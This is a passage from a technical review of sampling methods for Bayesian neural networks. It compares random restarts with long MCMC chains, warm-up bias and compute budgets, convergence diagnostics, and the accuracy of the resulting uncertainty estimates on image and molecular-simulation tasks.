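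A posterior of this kind has only one mode, so the exact result doesn't show whether the method weights multiple modes correctly. In a neural network, each member still settles in whichever minimum its optimiser reaches. The random anchors and targets can change which minimum that is, but they don't ensure that members reach each minimum in proportion to its posterior mass. Habscheid and Glaubitz did not test the method and used ordinary deep ensembles in their experiments.

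## How long each restart must run and how to divide a fixed budget

Besides wrong mode weights, all restarts can share the bias caused by stopping every run too early, which harms restarts more than one long chain. Suppose the bias in a class probability is $0.5e^{-t/200}$ after $t$ steps. After 200 steps of warm-up, it is still 0.18. If every run supplies one draw at that point, the average has a bias of 0.18 however many runs there are. A single chain that discards the same 200 steps and averages the next 100,000 has a bias of less than 0.0004, because the bias is negligible for nearly all the states it averages.

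Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, insist on a full warm-up for every chain, however many there are. They also explain that practitioners tolerate variance more readily than bias because variance can be estimated from the draws, while no good estimator of the bias exists.

The effect also appears outside weight sampling. *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) uses short chains inside a network to estimate the gradients for training. On a synthetic task with binary vectors, random restarts biased the gradients. Starting the chains from data, or from where the previous chains had stopped, worked far better.

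### Runs that never reach equilibrium

A bias that fades within a few hundred steps is easy to deal with, but in a neural network it may last longer than any feasible run. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, checked this using labels simulated by a network with weights drawn from the prior. As explained earlier, those weights are an exact posterior draw, so a chain that starts there shows what equilibrium looks like.

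The network had 50 inputs, ten ReLU hidden units and 521 parameters, with 2,084 training examples. Adding slight Gaussian noise before and after each activation function let a Gibbs sampler draw each group of variables given all the others. A chain that started with everything at zero reached the test error of the reference chain after about 100,000 steps. Two chains from random starts got stuck at a mean squared error of about 0.001, above the reference level, although R-hat between them was close to 1.

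The chain started at zero plausibly reached equilibrium, but equal test errors don't prove it, and Piccioli and colleagues treat the 100,000 steps as a lower bound. Relying on other checks would have meant stopping the chain sooner. R-hat between this chain and the reference chain settled near 1 after 60,000 steps. The average gradient of the log posterior, which should be zero at equilibrium, was already fluctuating around zero at step 20. These are representative runs on one problem, so they don't show that zero is a good starting point in general.

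In a larger test on 72 datasets, Piccioli and colleagues ran each sampler for 5.5 hours from starting points that did not use the true weights. Fewer runs reached equilibrium as the assumed noise got smaller. At one noise setting, HMC took about 130 seconds on average when it succeeded, compared with 3,200 for the Gibbs sampler, but it succeeded about 20% less often. The time limit was some 150 times HMC's average, so the failed runs were probably stuck rather than slightly slow. The average convergence time is therefore a poor guide to how long restarts should run, because it excludes failed runs, which would also contribute draws.

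Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, found the same problem with Langevin dynamics on networks with 500 inputs and ten hidden units. Their theory predicts that, once the training set is large enough, the hidden units of a typical posterior draw line up with those of the network that generated the labels. Runs that started near that network's weights behaved as predicted, but runs that started from random weights did so only with a larger training set. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues describe the range between these two training-set sizes as computationally hard, with exponentially slow convergence. If they are right, doubling the warm-up in that range would barely help.

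Starting near the true weights was not fully reliable either. With little data and a low temperature, some of those runs had errors below the theoretical minimum, probably because they had not moved far enough from where they started. Both studies used small networks and synthetic data, and networks with many spare units may be easier to sample.

### Dividing the budget between chains and steps

Suppose each of $K$ chains settles into a mode during its $B$ warm-up steps and stays there for all $S$ sampling steps. Let $V_b$ be the between-mode variance of a prediction, $V_w$ the within-mode variance and $\tau$ the autocorrelation time within a mode.

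One chain's average prediction differs from the overall mean for two reasons. The chain landed in a particular mode, which contributes $V_b$, and it took a limited number of correlated steps there, which contributes $V_w\tau/S$ if $S$ is at least $\tau$. Averaging $K$ independent chains divides both variances by $K$:

$$\text{expected squared error}=b^2+\frac{V_b}{K}+\frac{V_w\,\tau}{KS},\qquad \text{cost }C=K(B+S).$$

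The bias $b$ includes wrong mode weights as well as whatever the warm-up has left behind. Neither $K$ nor $S$ reduces it here. For a fixed cost, substituting $K=C/(B+S)$ turns the other two terms into

$$\frac1C\Big(BV_b+\tau V_w+SV_b+\frac{B\tau V_w}{S}\Big).$$

Only the last two terms inside the brackets depend on $S$. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$S^*=\sqrt{B\,\tau\,\frac{V_w}{V_b}}.$$

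A long warm-up makes it worth taking more from each run, while large differences between modes make it worth starting more runs.

If $B=1{,}000$, $\tau=50$, both variances are 0.01 and the target random error is 0.02, one draw per restart requires 50 runs and 50,050 steps. The best $S$, about 224, requires 31 runs and roughly a quarter fewer steps, about 37,900.

If the within-mode variance is only a tenth of the between-mode variance, $S^*$ falls to 71, and one draw per restart takes about 4% less compute than $S^*$ draws. The formula for $S^*$ assumes that $S$ is at least $\tau$, so a single draw, which has a within-mode variance of $V_w$ rather than $\tau V_w$, needs a separate comparison. The formula also overstates the error somewhat when $S$ is barely above $\tau$. With exponentially decaying autocorrelation, the true difference is about 2%, still in favour of one draw per restart.

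The next table gives the total steps needed for the same random error, relative to the total with one draw per restart, again with $B=1{,}000$ and $\tau=50$.

| Sampling steps per chain | $V_w/V_b=0.1$ | $V_w/V_b=1$ | $V_w/V_b=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 224 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.83 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 1.05 |

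The choice of $S$ need not be exact. With equal variances, halving or doubling it from 224 raises the compute needed by only 7%, so a rough estimate of the two variances from a few pilot chains is good enough. The best $S$ does vary between predictions, because longer chains are better for inputs on which the modes agree and more chains are better for inputs on which they disagree.

Sommer and colleagues took relatively few samples from each MILE chain and relied on the separately trained starting networks for exploration. MILE's 50,000 preparatory steps and 10,000 sampling steps fit the formula fairly well. If $\tau$ were 100 and the variances equal, the best $S$ would be about 2,200, but using 10,000 would require only 11% more computation for the same precision.

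The term $V_b/K$ also implies that the first few chains bring most of the gain. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* tested this with up to 10,000 chains of 1,000 samples each, on a network with four hidden layers of 16 units. The log-likelihood rose quickly over the first few chains and then kept rising slowly. Under the formula, 100 chains remove 99% of the between-mode variance. The slow rise after that may come from a few test points that have very low probability under most networks, since such points weigh heavily in a log-likelihood.

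### How much warm-up to buy

Bias often shrinks exponentially with the length of a run, while variance shrinks only in proportion to the budget. Margossian and Gelman illustrate this with a Langevin process that moves from one Gaussian to another. If the bias is $b_0e^{-B/T}$ and each restart supplies one draw with variance $V$, the expected squared error is about $b_0^2e^{-2B/T}+VB/C$. Setting its derivative with respect to $B$ to zero gives

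$$B^*=\frac T2\ln\frac{2b_0^2C}{VT}.$$

With $b_0=0.5$, $T=200$, $V=0.04$ and a budget of 100,000 steps, the best warm-up is 874 steps, which allows about 114 restarts. With ten times the budget, the best warm-up is 1,104 steps, which allows about 906 restarts. Most of the extra budget goes into restarts, but the warm-up also has to grow because at 874 steps the bias would be 0.0063, slightly more than the random error of 0.0059.

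This calculation covers only bias that decays at a known rate. It doesn't account for a plateau of unknown length, or for wrong mode weights in chains that can't switch modes.

### Restarting or waiting for a switch

When chains do switch modes, running one chain longer is an alternative to restarting. In the earlier model with two equally likely modes and a switching probability $p$ per step, a long chain needs about $1/p$ steps for each effective draw of the mode. A restart's dependence on its starting mode shrinks to $(1-2p)^B$ of its initial value after $B$ steps, so reducing it to 5% takes about $1.5/p$ steps.

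With $p=0.001$, continuing the same chain takes 999 steps per effective draw, while a restart warmed up long enough to give the correct mode weights takes about 1,500, or about 50% more. Restarts save computation only if the warm-up is much shorter than the switching time. The starting distribution then largely determines the mode weights, so they will be wrong unless that distribution already gives the modes nearly the right weights.

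### What restarts would have cost in the 2021 HMC run

The main CIFAR-10 experiment by Izmailov and colleagues shows how much computation repeated warm-up can require. It ran three chains of 290 iterations each and kept 720 draws. At 70,248 gradients per iteration, the 870 iterations took about 61 million gradients over the whole training set. If each draw had needed its own 50-iteration warm-up followed by one sampling iteration, the total would have been 36,720 iterations and about 2.6 billion gradients, 42 times as many.

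Each iteration takes about an hour and the 512 chips run three chains at once, so the actual design takes about 12 days and the restarts would take about 510 days. With 240 times as many chips, all 720 restarts could run at once and finish in 51 hours.

Even the 2.6 billion may be too low, because prediction quality had only just levelled off after 50 iterations. A little remaining drift hardly affects an average over the next 240 states of a single chain, but with restarts every draw would be taken right after those 50 iterations.

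The 720 restarts would give more information than 720 correlated draws. The size of the difference depends on whether the HMC chains switched between modes. With no switching, equal values for the two variances and a $\tau$ of five iterations, the best $S$ would be about 16, and the same 870 iterations would be enough for 13 chains instead of three. The variance of the average would fall from $0.34V_b$ to $0.10V_b$. However, single HMC chains did reach networks that contradicted each other, so assuming no switching is probably too pessimistic about the three long chains.

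### Elapsed time, memory and prediction

The design that uses the least total computation is not always the fastest to finish. In the example with equal variances, 50 one-draw restarts on 50 machines finish after 1,001 steps, while the 31 longer runs finish after 1,224. One draw per restart therefore takes 18% less time but uses about 32% more computation.

The accuracy someone needs limits how many chains are useful. Margossian and Gelman point out that 1,000 properly warmed-up chains with one draw each give an effective sample size of 1,000 for every quantity of interest. If an effective sample size of a few dozen is enough, the spare processors are better used for something else, such as speeding up each chain. Izmailov and colleagues did this by splitting every gradient computation across 512 chips.

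Robnik and Seljak (2026), in *Faster parallel MCMC*, designed a sampler for many parallel chains with one draw each. It starts without a Metropolis–Hastings test, because the test slows chains that begin far from the target. It estimates the remaining bias from averages over all the chains and reduces its step size as that bias falls. Once the averages stop changing much, it switches the test on. On standard benchmark problems, it typically took about a hundredth of the elapsed time of sequential samplers such as NUTS.

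This kind of tuning may not work for neural network posteriors. Sommer and colleagues, including Robnik and Seljak, rule out several earlier methods that set their parameters from the spread of the weights across chains. If the chains are in different modes, that spread reflects the distance between modes as well as the width of each one.

Restarts that each keep a single draw also need less storage. A network with 10 million weights takes up 40 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Storing all 224 states from each of 31 runs would take about 278 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for 50 single draws. Keeping five evenly spaced states per run cuts the 278 gigabytes to about 6. If autocorrelation decays exponentially, this increases the variance of the average by only about 4%.

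Each prediction then needs 155 passes through a network instead of 50. The longer runs saved about 12,100 sampling steps. If computing the gradient for one image takes about as much computation as three passes, and each step uses all 50,000 training images, the extra passes cancel that saving after about 17 million predictions. With mini-batches of 100 images, they cancel it after about 35,000. A model that serves many users may therefore need less computation overall with one draw per restart, even if sampling it took more.

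### Checking short runs

Ordinary R-hat is unsuitable for short chains even when they have converged. Margossian and colleagues prove that, for chains with non-negative autocorrelation, R-hat stays at or above about $\sqrt{1+1/E}$ however long the warm-up, where $E$ is the effective sample size of one chain. Getting below the 1.01 threshold therefore requires an $E$ of about 50. With $\tau=50$, that takes 2,500 sampling steps, far more than the 224 that minimise the computation needed for the estimate.

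Margossian and Gelman ran four chains on a model of an influenza outbreak, with 1,000 warm-up iterations each. They estimated the recovery time five times, using either 1,000 or ten sampling iterations per chain. The median was always 1.85 days with 1,000 iterations and between 1.79 and 1.86 days with ten, a difference of no medical importance. But with ten iterations R-hat ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, so they could not use it to confirm that the estimates were good.

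Nested R-hat, introduced earlier, avoids this by comparing groups of $M$ chains that share a starting point. With one draw per chain, random scatter adds exactly $1/M$ to the variance ratio, so Margossian and colleagues set the threshold at

$$\hat R_{\text{nested}}\le\sqrt{1+\frac1M+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the dependence on the starting point that the user will tolerate.

The diagnostic was tested on six distributions with up to 501 dimensions, using 2,048 chains in 16 groups of 128. When it was below the threshold, which is about 1.004 for $\delta=0.0001$, the errors were close to those expected from converged chains, though large errors were sometimes a little too frequent. The chains failed to converge on one distribution, which had two well-separated modes of unequal weight, and the diagnostic correctly stayed high.

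For 2,048 chains, Margossian and colleagues recommend between 8 and 256 starting points. Too few can miss a mode. If one start in ten leads to a certain mode, eight starts all miss it 43% of the time, and 64 starts only about 0.1% of the time. With too many, few chains share each starting point, so the group averages are noisy. Eight neural network runs would make only four pairs. The variance between pair averages should be about 0.5 times the variance within pairs, but if the predictions were Gaussian, this ratio would exceed 3.3 in one test out of 20 even after perfect convergence. Pooling the variances over many test inputs would reduce this noise.

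Nested R-hat can also miss wrong mode weights. If random moves early in a run decide which mode it reaches, regardless of where it started, every group contains the same mixture of modes. The group averages then agree, even though that mixture may not match the posterior.

If every run has its own starting point and supplies one draw, there are no groups to compare. One option is to continue the same runs to twice their length and check whether the average predictions change. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* uses a related check, plotting the quality of single draws and of 50-draw averages against the length of the warm-up. For one-draw restarts, the single-draw curve is the more direct guide because an average can hide poor individual networks. Both checks would wrongly suggest that the runs are long enough if the results levelled off only temporarily.

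Another test uses the gradient. Robnik and Seljak monitor an identity that holds for exact posterior draws:

$$-\mathbb E\big[(w_i-\mathbb E[w_i])\,\partial_j\log p(w\mid D)\big]=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }i=j,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This identity follows from integration by parts and still holds if any fixed number replaces $\mathbb E[w_i]$. Using zero and averaging over all $d$ weights gives $w\cdot\nabla U(w)/d$, where $U$ is the negative log posterior. One can compute this quantity from a single draw, and it should average 1 over the posterior. For a standard Gaussian posterior with 100,000 weights, one draw almost always gives a value within 0.015 of 1, whereas a network at a minimum of $U$ gives 0 because its gradient is zero. The test can therefore catch runs that have optimised but not yet moved out to where typical posterior draws lie.

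The integration-by-parts check can't detect wrong mode weights. If the density between modes is negligible, the identity holds within each mode separately, and therefore for any mixture of them. The simulated-label test can detect wrong mode weights, and it suits restarts well because it needs only one draw per run. If the restarts are stuck on a plateau, their training loss may be visibly worse than that of the true network weights on the first simulated dataset. Detecting wrong mode weights would take many datasets, each with its own set of restarts.

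## How accurate the resulting uncertainty estimates are

Draws can pass every convergence check and still be too few to measure uncertainty. The average prediction settles fairly quickly as draws accumulate, but estimating the spread around it takes many more draws. This matters most for designs with one draw per restart, because each draw takes so much computation that users tend to stop at a handful.

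### What eight draws can support

Suppose $K$ independent posterior draws give normally distributed predictions for some input. The relative standard error of their estimated variance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}.$$

*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* uses 8 draws in most of its experiments. For independent draws from a Gaussian posterior, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 53% of the true variance with 8 draws and 37% with 16. If the true variance is 1, the estimate from 8 draws falls between 0.24 and 2.29 in 95% of cases. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes 201 draws. The mean is easier to estimate, because its standard error with 8 draws is only about a third of the posterior standard deviation.

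Intervals taken directly from the draws have a similar limit. For any continuous distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of $K$ independent draws contains the next draw with probability $(K-1)/(K+1)$. This is 78% for 8 draws, so a 95% interval requires either assuming a shape for the distribution or taking at least 39 draws.

Separate modes make the variance estimate less accurate, because the predictions are then far from normal. Eight correctly weighted draws, like the eight starting points considered earlier, have a 43% chance of missing a mode with 10% of the posterior mass, and 16 draws have a 19% chance. For the earlier modes A and B, which hold 90% and 10% of the mass and predict 0.2 and 0.8, the true between-mode variance is 0.032. Eight draws give an estimate of zero if they all miss B, and 0.045 if exactly one lands in B. The relative standard error of the eight-draw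 estimate is 96%, compared with 53% for normal predictions.

Scores averaged over a large test set are more stable than individual error bars because errors at different inputs partly cancel. A calibration error computed from 8 networks may therefore be close to the value it would approach with many more networks, even though the error bar on any single prediction is unreliable.

The log-likelihood is an exception for some posteriors. Marek and colleagues found that it levelled off after about 20 draws from a cold posterior, but took about 200 draws to reach a similar value with DirClip, their prior that favours confident predictions. Single DirClip draws gave the correct class a log-probability below −10 on almost 10% of test images, while draws from the cold posterior never gave it one that low.

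It can take many draws to estimate a posterior's log-likelihood accurately. Suppose a tenth of the posterior draws give the correct class a probability of 1 and the rest give it $e^{-50}$. The exact average is 0.1, which has a log-likelihood of −2.3. With eight draws, there is a 43% chance that all of them give $e^{-50}$, in which case the log-likelihood is −50, so the expected log-likelihood is about −23. Marek and colleagues accordingly attribute DirClip's low log-likelihood to their small number of draws rather than to the posterior itself.

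### Distance from the HMC reference

Even a large number of draws can give inaccurate uncertainty estimates if they come from the wrong distribution. Izmailov and colleagues measured this kind of error on CIFAR-10 by comparing their HMC predictions with those of methods that need less computation. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which a method and HMC give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation measures the distance between their predictions, as in the earlier comparison of the HMC chains. The last two columns show results for corrupted test images.

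| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Variational Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
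| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Cyclical SGHMC, rescaled steps | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| HMC, one chain against two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |

The last row gives a realistic target, because even HMC chains differ from one another. On ordinary images, cyclical SGHMC came closest to that target, while the ensemble and SGLD were about equally far from it. According to the paper's text, the ensemble did better than SGLD and SGHMC in total variation on these images, but the paper's table shows it doing slightly worse than both.

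Izmailov and colleagues list three chains for SGLD and average over three runs, so each run was apparently a single chain. If so, one chain of SGLD, a biased sampler, came as close to HMC on this measure as 50 separately trained networks did. The chain ran for 10,000 epochs, while the networks took 25,000 in total.

The comparison is not entirely even. The ensemble's penalty on large weights seems to correspond to a prior variance of 1/10, whereas HMC and the mini-batch samplers used 1/5, so part of the ensemble's distance may come from targeting a slightly different posterior. Chance also contributes. For an image with two evenly matched classes, the mean prediction from 50 exact posterior draws could on average be up to about 0.06 in total variation from the true posterior average. The researchers also tuned every method for accuracy on validation images, so a sampler tuned to match HMC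 might have come closer.

The HMC samples then became the reference for a competition at the NeurIPS 2021 conference, which scored entries on how closely they matched the posterior instead of on accuracy. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) reports that every winning entry represented several modes. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the scores. The winner pooled several runs of a variational method and reached 78.7% agreement and a total variation of 0.198 on CIFAR-10. The second-place entry combined SGLD with Gaussians fitted around several solutions and reached 77.8% and 0.219. An ensemble similar to the randomised-MAP ensembles described earlier came third, with 77.3% and 0.210.

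These scores are far below those in the 2021 table, presumably because the competition's test was harder, so only the differences between entries are informative. Those differences are small, and the order varied between tasks. On a set of medical images, the second-placed entry had the highest agreement of the three, 89.0% against the winner's 88.4%. Since the top two entries also represented variation around each solution, the ranking can't show how much of their success came from finding more modes.

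The 2021 run is still the standard reference. A July 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describes full-data HMC as the gold standard and notes that approximations needing less computation often differ from it substantially. However, the HMC chains did not agree on every prediction and could all share an error. Being close to HMC is therefore good evidence of being close to the posterior only where HMC has converged.

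### Closer to the posterior but less useful

On corrupted images, the most exact sampler in the table had the lowest accuracy, about 6 percentage points below the ensemble and 8 below SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good results on these images may indicate a poor approximation to the posterior.

They suggest this happens because a typical posterior draw fits the training data less well than an optimised network, as expected of weights away from the bottom of a mode. Averaging hundreds of draws more than compensates for the poorer fit on ordinary images, but not on damaged ones. In a smaller experiment, they trained networks on clean handwritten digits and tested them on digits with strong noise added. A single optimised network still got nearly 60% right, while a single HMC draw got only about 20%. HMC at a temperature of 0.001, which keeps the draws close to the best-fitting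 weights, did about as well as ordinary training.

This result is not evidence that restarts sample the posterior better than long chains. If the explanation is right, the ensemble did better because its members are not posterior draws, and even perfectly independent posterior draws would do badly on corrupted images. The HMC chains did disagree more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones (total variation of 0.133 versus 0.074), so chain-to-chain error is also larger there.

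Methods closer to HMC were also not necessarily better calibrated on ordinary images. HMC's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy. SGLD and the rescaled cyclical sampler matched this underconfidence best, but the ensemble and the variational method were better calibrated.

HMC was better than the ensemble at recognising some unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to pick out images from other datasets. For photographs of house numbers, HMC had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images, the scores were almost the same, at 0.857 and 0.853. A method designed for this task reached 0.991 on the house numbers, so a user who only wants to detect unfamiliar inputs may not need posterior samples.

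### One chain or several in molecular simulations

A neural network potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, and its gradient gives the forces needed to simulate their motion. Simulations often reach arrangements unlike the training data, where good uncertainty estimates are most valuable. In *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav compared one chain, several chains and deep ensembles on three problems involving these potentials. Their mini-batch sampler was a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

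The first problem was to predict the energy of two particles from the distance between them. All 100 training points came from a narrow range of distances around the energy minimum. Each sampler supplied 100 draws in total, and the ensemble had ten networks. Ten NUTS chains served as the reference. The errors are fractions of the depth of the energy minimum.

| Method | Error within the training range | Uncertainty outside it |
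|---|---|---|
| One SGLD chain | 0.011 | Far too small |
| Ten SGLD chains | 0.023 | Close to NUTS, but too large at medium distances |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.025 | Close to NUTS, but too small at short distances |
| Ten NUTS chains | 0.014 | Reference |

The single chain had the lowest error within the range of the training data but was badly overconfident outside it. Testing only on held-out points from the training range would have favored the single chain. A single NUTS chain also stayed in one mode, so the problem was not limited to the sampler that used less compute. For all three methods, the predicted standard deviations tended to match the actual errors better as the number of random starts increased.

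The second problem was liquid water, with each molecule reduced to a single particle. The ensemble's eight networks were each trained for 100 epochs, while each of the eight SGLD chains ran for 10,000. Even so, the ensemble predicted forces with the lowest error, 135.8 kJ/(mol nm), compared with 136.6 for several chains and 137.2 for one. Most of this error was unavoidable noise from simplifying the molecules.

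Thaler and colleagues then used the networks to simulate water and checked the angles between neighbouring molecules. At 298 K, the physical temperature of the training data, the ensemble's intervals covered the correct distribution of angles, but single-chain and multi-chain SGLD were both overconfident. The multi-chain design was overconfident mainly because its average was inaccurate, and to a lesser extent because its spread was too small. At 260 K, which the networks had not seen in training, the single chain was highly overconfident. The multi-chain design and the ensemble gave accurate intervals, and the ensemble's were slightly better.

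Thaler and colleagues ran these chains at a posterior temperature of 0.01 because, with 100 training configurations, the untempered posterior (temperature 1) produced unstable simulations. They needed 1,000 configurations before sampling at a temperature of 1 gave accurate networks. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 makes the modes much narrower and the barriers between them higher, which puts a single chain at a disadvantage and means that sampling within a mode adds less. That may be one reason sampling around each solution helped so much less here than in the MILE experiments.

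### Coverage of random-restart ensembles

Coverage, the fraction of intervals that contain the true value, tests intervals directly. It should be about 90% for 90% intervals. In October 2026, Habscheid and Glaubitz measured coverage for ensembles of 50 networks on the earlier problem of recovering a signal with sudden jumps. At each grid point, they formed intervals from the quantiles of the 50 predictions, at nominal levels from 50% to 99%, and then counted how often the intervals contained the true signal.

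The mean squared gap between actual and nominal coverage was 0.134 with a Cauchy prior and 0.0405 with GSBL, a new prior under which the weights and bias of each hidden unit share a variance that training also adjusts. These values correspond to typical gaps of about 37 and 20 percentage points. The Cauchy ensemble's intervals were too narrow, and the GSBL ensemble's were too wide.

The starting weights also differed, with the Cauchy networks starting from the software's default weights and the GSBL networks from draws from their prior. The next table separates the two choices. Errors are relative to the size of the signal. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, penalises both inaccurate and overconfident predictions, and lower is better.

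| Prior | Starting weights | Error of the average | Average error of the members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | Default | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.048 |
| Cauchy | From prior | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.078 |
| GSBL | Default | 0.192 | 0.208 | 0.084 |
| GSBL | From prior | 0.111 | 0.166 | 0.038 |

GSBL had the best CRPS of the four when its starting weights were drawn from its prior, and the worst when it used the default ones. The coverage results therefore apply only to particular combinations of prior and starting distribution. The table also shows that disagreement among ensemble members can help. The members of the best GSBL ensemble were individually less accurate than those of the best Cauchy ensemble, but their errors cancelled more, so their average was slightly better.

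The coverage figures come from one signal, and neighbouring grid points tend to be covered or missed together, so a different signal could give quite different figures. Even with 50 exact posterior draws, the quantiles could not give a true 99% interval, because the full range of the draws contains only 96% of further draws on average. An exact posterior has the right coverage on average over signals drawn from the prior, but it may not have the right coverage for one fixed signal, which may be unusual under that prior.

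Habscheid and Glaubitz call deep ensembles a heuristic because the spread of the members mixes the structure of the posterior with the randomness of optimisation. They also discarded one of ten networks in a two-dimensional problem because its training loss was about seven times higher than the others'. Thaler and colleagues similarly left out one of their chains for water because its networks were poor. Discarding an obvious failure is sensible, but it changes the weights of the solutions by hand, and with ten runs, each decision to keep or discard one affects a tenth of the total weight.

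### Errors that more chains cannot repair

Let $\hat p$ be the probability that a set of draws gives to some outcome, $p_{\text{post}}$ the exact Bayesian model average and $p^*$ the true frequency of the outcome. The error then has two parts:

$$\hat p-p^*=\underbrace{(\hat p-p_{\text{post}})}_{\text{sampler}}+\underbrace{(p_{\text{post}}-p^*)}_{\text{model, prior and limited data}}.$$

The number and length of the chains affect only the first part. The two parts can cancel. If the true frequency is 0.8 and the exact average is 0.6, a biased sampler that gives 0.75 will score better on test data than a perfect one. Better sampling would then make the predictions worse, as may have happened on the corrupted images.

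The third molecular problem is an especially clear case of model error. Thaler and colleagues trained networks to match the forces in a detailed simulation of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, and used them to predict how often the molecule takes each shape. After they removed simulations that had become stuck in physically impossible shapes, the single chain again underestimated the uncertainty, and the intervals from several chains and from the ensemble were also too narrow to account for the errors.

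The network was flexible enough to do better, since training it with a different objective gave accurate results. But the posterior density of those accurate weights was $e^{-25872}$ times that of a network from the SGLD chain, so a perfect sampler would practically never draw them, no matter how many times it restarted. The likelihood was higher for networks with more accurate forces, but the networks that matched the forces best did not give the most accurate shapes. Ten times as much training data of the same kind did not significantly reduce the error either.

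Changing the model improved the uncertainty estimates in the water problem. When the network received the physical temperature as an input, the ensemble's intervals for the density of water widened away from the training temperature and contained the correct values. Without that input, the intervals hardly widened and were too narrow, because all the networks lacked the same information and made similar wrong predictions.

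Changing the prior can matter just as much. In the image experiments by Marek and colleagues, the standard posterior underfitted the augmented training data and reached 89% test accuracy. Strengthening the DirClip prior raised this to almost 94% with the same type of sampler. More draws from the standard posterior would have made the estimate of its average more precise but would not have removed the underfitting.

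Poor coverage on real data can come from the sampler or the model, and the simulated-label test described earlier helps distinguish the two. In that test, the prior and the likelihood are correct by construction, so exact posterior intervals have the right coverage on average over many simulated datasets. If the sampler's intervals have the wrong average coverage there, the error comes from the sampler. If their coverage is right in the test but wrong on real data, the model or prior is the more likely cause, although the real posterior may also be harder to sample than the simulated ones.
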